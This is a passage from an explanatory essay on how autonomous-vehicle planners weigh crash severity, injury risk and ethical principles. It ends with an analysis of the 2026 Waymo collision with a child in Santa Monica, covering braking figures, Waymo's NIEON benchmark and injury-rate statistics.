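None of the learned controllers in the emergency tests had to choose between two crashes, but other groups build planners for that choice. These planners usually give up the worst-case guarantee of a safety value function and search for the path that does the least harm if other road users move roughly as expected. The path they choose depends on a hand-written severity function, and apparently minor decisions in writing it can determine who gets hit.

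### A map of severities

Wang and Gerdts (2024), in *Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Collision Severity*, lay a map over the road that gives every point a severity:

$$c=C\;v_{\text{rel}}\;f(x,y)$$

C is a rating for the type of object at that point, and v<sub>rel</sub> is the object's speed relative to the car. The function f is 1 inside the object's outline and falls smoothly to zero outside it, which can represent measurement uncertainty. In one set of ratings, a pedestrian has 40, a bus 30, a car 20, and a building or bus station 10. Another set raises the pedestrian's rating to 200. Wang and Gerdts chose these numbers for illustration and want a commission of experts to set the real ones.

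The planner then solves two problems in order. It first finds the lowest possible total severity J*, where the total is the integral of c² over time, summed over all obstacles. Many paths may share this total. On an open road, for example, every path that stays well clear of all obstacles has a total of about zero. The planner therefore searches among the paths whose total is at most J* + ε, with ε very small, and selects the one that needs the least steering, so reducing steering can raise the total severity by at most ε.

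In the simulations, a car drives at 10 m/s towards a junction. A stationary car is in its lane about two seconds ahead, and there are pedestrians to one side. When two parked cars stand on the other side, the planner steers into one of them. When four pedestrians stand there instead, it keeps farther away. In another comparison, all six pedestrians are first rated 40, and then a small child rated 200 replaces one of them. The car now passes the child on the opposite side.

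Because the planner squares the ratings, the child counts as much as 25 adults at the same speed and for the same length of overlap. The integral over time also raises the score for hitting long objects. If the map drew a pedestrian 0.5 m across and a car 4.5 m long, driving through the pedestrian would score less than half as much as driving the length of the car, although the pedestrian's rating is twice as high. Scoring only the first contact would remove this error.

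Wang and Gerdts wanted to study steering, so they restricted the car's acceleration, and its speed hardly changed. Their coordinates put roughly 14 m of clear road between it and the stationary car. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 6.3 m. The simulations show that the ratings control the path, but a real car in that position should have braked.

### From change of speed to probability of injury

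Ratings like these rank objects, but they don't estimate what happens to people. An *injury-risk curve* does, by giving the probability of an injury of a certain gravity for each change of speed. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, fitted such curves to American crash records. For road user A in a collision with B, they first calculate delta-v, written Δv here. As before, it is the closing speed v<sub>c</sub> multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If the two directions of travel differ by an angle α, the closing speed follows from

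$$v_c^2=(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2$$

The harm to A is then

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, fitted to the probability of at least one serious injury. The constant c<sub>area</sub> depends on where the impact falls on the vehicle. One set of constants applies to people inside vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists.

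Delta-v and the separate curves together explain why the same energy can barely shake a driver and badly injure a pedestrian. In the earlier example of a car that hits a pedestrian with 3.6 kJ, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s. Two 1,500 kg cars reach the same energy at a closing speed of 3.1 m/s, and each changes speed by only 1.5 m/s. The table uses constants chosen for illustration (c₁ = 0.3 per m/s for everyone, c₀ = 6 inside a car and 4 outside, and no term for the place of impact):

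| Person | Change of speed | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupant, 3.6 kJ collision with another car | 1.5 m/s | 0.4% |
| Car occupant in a harder crash | 9.5 m/s | 4% |
| Pedestrian, 3.6 kJ collision with a car | 9.5 m/s | 24% |

Most of the difference comes from mass, since the lighter party undergoes nearly all the change of speed. The rest comes from protection. A belt and a crumpling front end might spread a change of 9.5 m/s over 60 cm, for an average deceleration of about 8 g. Over 10 cm, the average would be 46 g. A pedestrian also usually hits the ground afterwards.

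A planner needs a single scale to compare hitting a wall with hitting a person. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) predicts how far the car would crumple against a rigid barrier and how fast it would hit a pedestrian, and turns each into a cost of the same form. The car always takes the path with the lowest cost. In *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles* (2022), Wang, Zhou and colleagues instead train a model on crash data to predict injuries fast enough to use while driving.

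Where a car is hit matters because a door protects its occupant less than a bonnet does. Parseh's thesis, *Pre-crash Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Unavoidable Collision Scenarios* (2022), derived a relation between impact location and injury severity from accident records. In an emergency, her planner picks the precomputed trajectory with the lowest predicted severity for the people in the vehicle. Parseh and several co-authors published the method in *A Data-Driven Method Towards Minimizing Collision Severity for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021). The thesis extends it to the motion after the impact, which a score based only on the first contact ignores, so the planner can reject a mild first contact that would throw the car into something worse.

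In *Agreeing on how to collide* (2021), an interview with her university, KTH, Parseh says that a car relying on accident records from a region with different kinds of accidents would make different decisions. She thinks that manufacturers need common reactions in dangerous situations, because human drivers would otherwise face cars that behave differently from place to place. The records also describe crashes that people were trying to avoid, so they contain few examples of the combinations of speed and angle that a planner will produce when it deliberately turns the car's strong side towards an impact.

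### Establishing that no way out is left

A planner should start choosing among crashes only when it is in an inevitable collision state, meaning that it can no longer avoid a crash. A negative V isn't enough to show this, since it only means that the other party could force a collision. Savino, Brown and colleagues (2015) use inevitability as a trigger for a car that is about to hit a motorcycle, so that the car slows down without waiting for the driver. They tested the trigger in two-dimensional simulations of real crashes from Italy, Sweden and Australia, and found that it could work in typical ones.

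For a stationary obstacle, two short formulas give a first answer. Braking at a avoids the collision if the time to collision is more than v/(2a). Swerving with sideways acceleration a takes √(2y/a) seconds to move the car sideways by y metres, whatever its speed. With a = 8 m/s² and 2 m to move:

| Speed | Latest time to brake | Latest time to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.63 s | 0.71 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 s | 0.71 s |
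| 30 m/s | 1.88 s | 0.71 s |

At 20 m/s, a car that can no longer stop therefore has another half second to start steering around the obstacle, if the space beside it is free. Steering delays like the one on X1 shorten this period. Even after both times have passed, braking and steering together might still prevent the crash, so the formulas don't prove that it is unavoidable.

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, search for such combinations by growing a tree of randomly sampled manoeuvres from the car's current state. Their planner chooses a branch that avoids the collision if it finds one, and otherwise switches to branches that stop the car or reduce its momentum before the impact. They simulated a lorry blocking a T-junction, with 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road. Emergency braking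 avoided 45% of the collisions, and steering raised this to 81%.

Only 22 combinations, or 1.9%, produced a crash that the planner could not avoid but could make less severe. In about 18%, Arab and colleagues count the crash as one that could be neither avoided nor made less severe. They explain this gap by saying that stopping and steering are almost equally difficult at this junction, so both become impossible at about the same time. That fits poorly with their own finding that steering avoided many more crashes than braking.

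The 1.9% also depends on what counts as softening. A car at 20 m/s with half a second left can brake at 8 m/s² and lose 40% of its kinetic energy before the impact, which most people would call worthwhile. In eight extra runs with different gaps beside the lorry, steering never avoided the crash when the gap was narrow, but a controlled slide into the lorry lowered the severity in 75% of cases. The 1.9% is weak evidence that severity costs rarely matter, and it has little bearing on a boxed-in car.

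Steering also halved the average impact speed, from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. That average seems to count an avoided collision as zero, because the paper calls the remaining crashes high-energy. If so, the crashes that still happened averaged about 47 km/h with steering and 34 km/h with braking alone, because steering prevented the ones that were easiest to avoid.

A random search cannot prove that no collision-free path exists, because another sample might have found one. Arab and colleagues checked that braking could not have prevented any of the crashes they classed as hopeless, but they didn't check whether swerving could have. Other people's movements add uncertainty. Parseh's planner therefore switches to reducing the severity of the crash once the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold. A low threshold leaves more time to reduce the severity, but also causes some collisions that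 would not otherwise have happened. In her studies, the resulting severity differed by a statistically significant amount between different ways of setting the threshold.

### Avoid first, or add everything up

A threshold is a compromise between two ways of combining probability and severity. A planner with a *strict order* first minimizes the probability of a collision, then uses severity only to choose among the paths that remain. A planner with a *weighted sum* multiplies the severity of each possible crash by its probability, adds the results for each path, and chooses the path with the lowest total.

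Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) has an example in which the strict order does badly. A bus drifts into the lane of an automated car on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge and certainly crash severely, hit the bus head-on in a moderate crash, or try to squeeze past. If it tries to squeeze past and the bus corrects its course, there is no crash. But the bus probably won't, in which case the car hits it with only a corner of its front and the crash is severe.

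Suppose a severe crash costs 100, a moderate one costs 30, and the bus fails to correct its course 80% of the time. A planner that uses the strict order squeezes past, at an expected cost of 80, because this is the only path that might avoid a collision. A planner that uses a weighted sum chooses the head-on crash, at a cost of 30, unless the chance of the bus failing to correct its course is below 30%.

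The weighted sum is harder to defend when the severe crash is unlikely. Suppose that a car passes a parked van, and there is a 3% chance that someone steps out from behind it too late for the car to stop. By the pedestrian curve above, an impact at 10 m/s would seriously injure that person 24% of the time. The car could move over, but then it would scrape a guard rail with a probability of 95%, and each scrape has a 0.1% chance of seriously injuring its passenger. Over a thousand such encounters:

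| Planner | Path | Collisions | Serious injuries expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | Keeps its distance from the rail | 30 with pedestrians | 7 |
| Weighted sum | Scrapes the rail | 950 with the rail | 1 |

The case for the weighted sum is that it prevents six serious injuries in exchange for a lot of vehicle damage. A strict order can't make this trade, however little damage it involves. It treats a scratched door and a dead pedestrian as the same event, as a fixed collision penalty does in machine learning.

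The first objection to this choice is that the 3% estimate may be wrong. The two paths are equally dangerous when the chance of someone stepping out is about 0.4%. If the true figure is 0.2%, the planner causes 950 collisions and makes serious injuries more likely. Engineers can check whether events predicted at 30% happen about 30% of the time, but distinguishing 0.2% from 3% for a particular kind of van on a particular kind of street takes far more data. The planner also deliberately causes damage to prevent an event that usually would not have occurred. The owner of the rail could fairly complain, and so could a regulator whose rules forbid the car to cause preventable collisions. Neither row includes the option of slowing down before reaching the van, which people would rightly ask about.

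Shang and Eskandarian measured this trade-off with their controller that protects the driver's seat. Without the extra protection, the car avoided a collision in 111 of the 192 cases and was hit at the driver's position in 21. With it, the car avoided a collision in 109 cases and was hit there in 12. Nine fewer hits at the driver's position seems worth two more crashes. A slower search method, which had a minute to plan each case, reduced those hits to two but avoided only 94 collisions. That is ten fewer hits than with the protective controller, but 15 more crashes.

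Weighted sums cause worse problems when they include goals other than safety. *Optimization-Based Path-Planning for Connected and non-Connected Automated Vehicles* (2021) adds a penalty for driving below the desired speed at each time step. In rare situations, the plan with the lowest total penalty is to crash into the car ahead for the first few steps and then drive on at full speed, because waiting behind it adds a penalty at every step. The planner therefore follows a strict rule: it discards any such path and tries again with a lower desired speed and half the planning horizon.

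Most practical designs mix the two. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts candidate paths into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level that contains any. It compares valid paths on a sum of risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it minimises risk alone. One test for validity is a *maximum acceptable risk*, which can keep the car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous, however much time overtaking would save.

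Parseh's threshold gives reasonable results in both examples here. At 50%, the planner would soften the crash with the bus and avoid hitting the guard rail. Near the threshold, however, a small change in the estimate from one moment to the next can switch the car from avoiding a crash to preparing for one.

### Whose risk goes into the sum

All these comparisons require a choice of whose injuries to count. Parseh's measure covers the occupants of the automated vehicle, and Shang and Eskandarian protect its driver's seat. Such a planner assigns little penalty to hitting a pedestrian, because the impact barely changes the car's own speed. *Autonomous Vehicle Cost Prediction Based Decision Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions* implements both ethical egoism, which puts the car's own occupants first, and utilitarianism, which minimises total harm.

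Public opinion leans towards minimising total harm. In four experiments, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected the choice. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that buyers benefit as passengers from a car that protects its passengers regardless of the harm to others, so manufacturers have a reason to sell one.

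Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, compare what happens when a car counts its own risk, other people's, or both. Risk is again the expected severity, as in the method that Tolksdorf and colleagues had published a month earlier:

$$R=\int_{\text{collisions}} s(z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

where z stands for the positions, headings and speeds at one moment, p(z) is their probability density and s(z) is the severity of the collision they would produce.

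Each encounter has two risks. R<sub>car</sub> is the risk from the automated car's point of view, and R<sub>other</sub> is the risk from the other road user's. They can differ because a crash between a car and a lorry is worse for the car, or because one party can't predict the other. A driver with an automated car in the blind spot faces more uncertainty than the automated car does. With N other road users, the planner minimises one of three costs, along with its deviation from the intended route and speed:

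$$J_{\text{ego}}=\frac{w}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\gamma_n R_{\text{car}},\qquad J_{\text{alt}}=\frac{w}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\gamma_n R_{\text{other}},\qquad J_{\text{col}}=\frac{J_{\text{ego}}+J_{\text{alt}}}{2}$$

The sums run over the time steps n of the plan and the other road users o. The factor γ<sub>n</sub> gives less weight to later risks, and w sets the weight of risk relative to progress. The costs are called egoistic, altruistic and collective.

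The group simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 from recordings of an American motorway. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with three levels of uncertainty about what the other drivers could predict. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost of every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk cost, because it exposed its own car to much more risk without consistently helping others more than the collective planner did.

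Taking others into account slowed the collective planner very little. At the T-junctions, it covered about 52 m on average, nearly the same as the egoistic planner, while the altruistic planner covered between 46 and 51 m. In one merging scene, the collective planner took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and fell back to a larger gap when they could not.

The size of the benefit is less certain. As expected, each planner did well on the quantity it was built to minimise, and the results are risk costs rather than injuries. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models of what others expect are still rare. They also kept speeds almost the same in both points of view, because with different speeds their energy model would have made the two hard to compare.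 The experiment therefore mainly tests who can predict whom, and provides little evidence about who would be hurt more.

### Five principles and the German rules

Geisslinger and colleagues put more weight on who would be hurt. Their planner calculates a separate risk for each road user, the collision probability times the harm H, and adds up several costs. The *Bayes* term is the average risk. The *equality* term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The *maximin* term, taken from John Rawls's theory of justice, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A *responsibility* term reduces the weight given to people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk.

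These terms can conflict. Suppose that a car has three ways to pass a cyclist, with the same worst possible harm in each:

| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average risk | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 7 |
| B | 4% | 3% | 3.5% | 1% | 4.5 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5 |

With equal weights, the planner chooses B, which shifts risk from the cyclist to the passenger and seems fair. But if B is blocked, it chooses C over A, even though nobody is safer in C and the passenger's risk is five times as high. Philosophers raise this problem in the levelling-down objection to equality. A smaller weight on the equality term would prevent it here, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to public debate. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published commentary that also objects that the principles can conflict.

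In 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights, the planner exposed the car's passengers to about the same risk as a selfish planner did, but exposed others to much less. Among the hundred highest risks, the reduction was largest for pedestrians and cyclists. But in the crashes that occurred, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility term out of these tests because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

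Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise this planner for ignoring how road users differ, both in how severe a crash is for them and in what each can predict. The criticism holds for prediction but seems too strong for severity, because the formula for Δv gives the lighter party the larger change of speed, and pedestrians have their own injury curve. The two approaches could be combined by using the injury curves to calculate s(z) for each person.

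In 2017, an ethics commission convened by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above property and animals. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, or offsetting victims against one another. Under the rules, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable, but the people who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice those who have no part in creating them.

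Wang and Gerdts's higher rating for a child would break the rule on age. A planner that counts only harm to its own passengers is hard to reconcile with the rule on sacrifice. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, sex and quality of life out of their harm model, and they cite the code's support for balancing risks. They argue that a planner that continually distributes small risks rarely has to decide who lives. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because adding up risks still lets one person's gain offset another's loss. The rules allow reducing injuries as a general aim, but they don't make clear how far a cost function may go in pursuing it.

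The planner works out where each road user could legally go, and if a collision would happen outside that area, the responsibility term discounts the risk to that person. This is meant to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. But a child chasing a ball and a person fleeing an attacker also leave the permitted area, and the software can't distinguish them from someone testing the car. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this limit and never let the discount reach 100%.

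### The helmeted rider

The philosopher Patrick Lin asks what a car should do if it must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the rider with the helmet has a 20% chance of serious injury and the other has a 40% chance, a planner that minimises severity steers into the rider with the helmet, who is punished for taking care. Such a planner would also steer towards vehicles with better crash protection, and riders and buyers might conclude that protection makes them a target.

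Adding fairness terms to the sum does not change the choice. Geisslinger's three terms (the average risk, the greatest harm and the difference in risk between the two riders) are all lower if the car hits the rider with the helmet. A responsibility discount for riding without a helmet could reverse the choice, but the car would then steer toward the rider it is more likely to injure.

One reply is that the effect on behaviour would be tiny. In this example, the helmet halves the chance of serious injury in every crash, including those where no car chooses between riders. Wearing it would leave the rider worse off only if it more than doubled the number of crashes, and cars very rarely have to make that choice. This addresses the incentive, but the rider who gets hit still has a grievance.

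Another reply is to keep protective equipment out of the severity function. Geisslinger's harm model contains mass, speed, angle, place of impact and whether a person is inside a vehicle, so two riders on similar motorcycles count the same with or without helmets. Ignoring helmets leads to some extra injuries in the rare cases where the difference would have mattered. The model still assigns less harm to hitting a car than a cyclist, and less to hitting a heavy car than a light one at the same speed. Few people would object to the first preference, since the driver of the car might walk away from an impact that would kill the cyclist. The second is closer to the helmet case, because it makes the owner of a heavier car the preferred target. It is easier to defend, though, because a heavier car, unlike a helmet, puts everyone else at greater risk. For this reason, Geisslinger and colleagues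 assign motorised road users a small share of responsibility that depends on their mass.

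## A robotaxi that hit a child at reduced speed: Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, braked hard but still hit a nine-year-old girl at low speed. Waymo argued that the collision was less severe than it would have been with a human driver, who would have hit her at a much higher speed. Critics replied that a careful driver would have been going slower in the first place.

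### What investigators have established

The fullest account is the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles. At about 8:30 in the morning, the robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

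According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a simulation, and Waymo's statement omits the response time and distances used in it. The NTSB also gives the car's speed before braking as 17 mph. It has video from the car and from a school camera, but its preliminary account gives no impact speed. That figure comes only from Waymo, whose crash report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), puts it at 6 mph.

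The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency wants to know whether the car was appropriately cautious in those surroundings and how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit. The car was within the limit at the point of impact, which the NTSB places in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph one.

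Neither agency seems to have published a finding on the cause by late 2026. The NHTSA inquiry described in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) is separate.

### Half a metre short of stopping

Braking at a constant 8 m/s², a car needs 3.6 m to stop from 17 mph and 0.45 m from 6 mph. If the Waymo car braked this hard and hit the girl at 6 mph, it was therefore about half a metre short of stopping, and V was −0.45 m when braking began. This is an illustration, since the real braking force and distances are not public. It also assumes that the modelled human arrived at 17 mph:

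| | Waymo car | Modelled attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at contact | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| Distance covered while braking | 3.2 m | 1.2 m |
| V when braking began | −0.45 m | −2.4 m |
| Impact energy, as a share of the energy at 17 mph | 12% | 68% |

Braking cut the car's impact energy to about an eighth of what it would have been. The modelled human starts braking 2 m later, about a quarter of a second at 17 mph, and that delay makes the impact energy more than five times as high.

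### How a hidden pedestrian makes V jump

Before the girl came into view, a controller that calculated V from the objects it could see would have got a positive value, indicating safety. If the lane was clear for 20 m, V was about +16 m. If she then appeared 3.2 m ahead and the car braked at once, V was −0.45 m. On the Stanford car X1, V took a few tenths of a second to fall by 0.8 m. Here it would have fallen by almost 17 m from one sensor reading to the next, and no control input could have prevented that.

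This does not contradict the result that V never decreases under the optimal control, because that result assumes the state includes everyone the car could hit. The girl was there before the sensors could detect her. If V had been calculated with full knowledge of her position and movements, it would have been lower earlier, perhaps while the car could still stop. A controller can therefore end up with a negative V even if it responds correctly to everything the sensors detect.

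Engineers can allow for hidden people by assuming that someone may run out from behind any vehicle, as the PassAvoid planner does at every edge of its view. But the car must drive very slowly to guarantee that it will have stopped before that person reaches its path. Suppose the car passes the queue with 1 m to spare and a child can run at 3 m/s. She could be in its path a third of a second after appearing. To stop by then, the car could be going no faster than 6 mph, even if it reacted instantly.

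A smaller reduction in speed would not prevent every collision with a child who runs out, but it could have prevented this one. If the car starts braking at the same point and with the same force, whatever that force is, it stops in time from any speed below √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph.

| Approach speed | Speed at contact | Energy relative to the 6 mph impact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 10 times |
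| 20 mph | 12 mph | 4 times |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 1 |
| 15 mph | Stops before contact | – |

At the 15 mph limit that had applied 12 m earlier, the car would have stopped about 35 cm short of her. At the 25 mph limit that applied where she crossed, it would have hit her at 19 mph. These figures understate the effect of speed, because a faster car also travels farther before it starts braking. The girl was crossing from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she was almost out of its path and might also have had time to get across if the car had arrived slightly later.

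### The attentive driver in Waymo's model

Waymo's 14 mph figure appears to come from NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), which Waymo first released in 2022, describes the model. No real driver is always this attentive, so the model is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

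The model assumes that a driver expects the road to stay clear and responds when enough surprising evidence has built up to change that belief. For each type of conflict, analysts mark when the evidence starts and when it is complete, and call the interval the ramp-up time. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the response time is a linear function of this interval, fitted to people who had their eyes on the road. A driver therefore takes longer to respond to a car that slows gradually than to a person who jumps out. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by choosing a shorter response time.

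The modelled driver then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² after just over a quarter of a second. The simulation also tests braking while swerving to each side, and excludes any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object.

The model takes over only after a conflict has begun. Until then it copies the Waymo car's driving, including its speed, and Scanlon and colleagues state that it does not account for how a driver manages blocked views. If Waymo used it this way in Santa Monica, the 14 mph figure estimates only how fast an attentive driver would have been going when they hit the girl, had they approached exactly as the Waymo car did.

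### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects to this restriction. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a competent driver adjusts to the risks of a scene before anyone steps out, and that a child appearing between stopped vehicles is a normal event at school drop-off. The car had just let a passenger out in front of the school, so children were to be expected there.

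The braking figures support his argument. A driver who reacted a quarter of a second later than the car, like the modelled human, but approached at about 12 mph could still have stopped in time, a better result than the car's. Koopman makes a similar point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), where he says that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records.

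His contrast with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit" fits this car less well, because it was going 8 mph below the limit. The software may have slowed the car because of the school, or the car may still have been accelerating out of the turn, so the lower speed doesn't establish whether the software was programmed to be cautious there. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

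Others defend the car by comparing it with ordinary drivers. According to The Autopian, a car website, a human would probably have hit the girl too. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner of a local parents' group calls distracted and speeding human drivers the most persistent threat to children. Both may be right about typical drivers, but the new UN rules for automated driving compare the car with a competent and careful driver, who would probably have slowed down.

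Waymo does not seem to have answered Koopman directly. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. Besides simulating emergency braking and swerving, ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, an ability Koopman says NIEON lacks. The announcement does not mention Santa Monica, and Waymo has apparently not published how fast ReD would have driven down 24th Street.

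### Collisions prevented and collisions softened

Scanlon and colleagues' reconstructions of fatal crashes also show how much it matters to be cautious earlier. They requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and used an outside engineering firm's reconstructions of 91 of them. Excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads left 72. They then simulated these crashes with Waymo's software in place of either the driver who started the conflict or the one who had to respond.

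The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. In the 39 cases where it had to respond to someone else:

| Outcome with Waymo's software | Cases |
|---|---|
| Avoided by earlier driving, without an emergency manoeuvre | 20 |
| Avoided by emergency braking or steering | 12 |
| Collided, but with a lower risk of serious injury | 4 |
| Hit from behind, where neither caution nor evasion helped | 3 |

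In the 16 cases that needed an emergency manoeuvre, the NIEON model prevented ten collisions, made five less severe and did not reduce the severity of one. Waymo's software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk in these cases, as measured with injury-risk curves, and NIEON removed 84%. Counting reductions in severity as well as prevented collisions therefore narrows the gap between the two.

In the one crash that the NIEON model did not make less severe, a car turned left across its path. The model used the Waymo car's speed, which was at the speed limit, while the original driver had been travelling just below it. The model could not brake to below the original impact speed, and the estimated risk of injury was slightly higher than in the real crash.

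Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented ten, a difference of only two cases, and Waymo's own researchers made the comparison. The result for severity is more consistent, since the software had a lower injury risk in all six collisions that NIEON failed to prevent. But the software avoided 20 crashes through earlier driving and only 12 through emergency manoeuvres, and the comparison cannot test the earlier driving because NIEON copies it.

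Scanlon and colleagues consider avoiding every collision infeasible. The three rear-end crashes illustrate the surrounded-car argument in practice, because a car waiting in a queue may have nowhere to go when the driver behind fails to stop.

### What a lower injury rate can establish

According to Waymo's analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Its cars were in 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or roughly seven instead of 94.

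An independent study had similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American institute funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The rate for all crashes, including those without injuries, ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These rates also reflect how well a car avoids conflicts, which NIEON leaves out. A car that slows early and never meets a conflict adds miles without adding crashes, so the low rate is good evidence that Waymo's cars avoid many dangerous situations as well as reacting quickly to them. It does not show that the car approached the school in Santa Monica slowly enough, and it does not guarantee safety, since about 185 injury crashes still happened. The rates also count an impact at 6 mph the same as one at 14 mph if both cause an injury.

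The rarest crashes remain hard to assess. At an average of 30 mph, 270 million miles is 9 million hours of driving. That is less than 1% of the billion hours per fatal accident that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected society to demand.

An injury rate also leaves out dangerous situations that end without contact. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction area and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these incidents would not have raised its injury rate.
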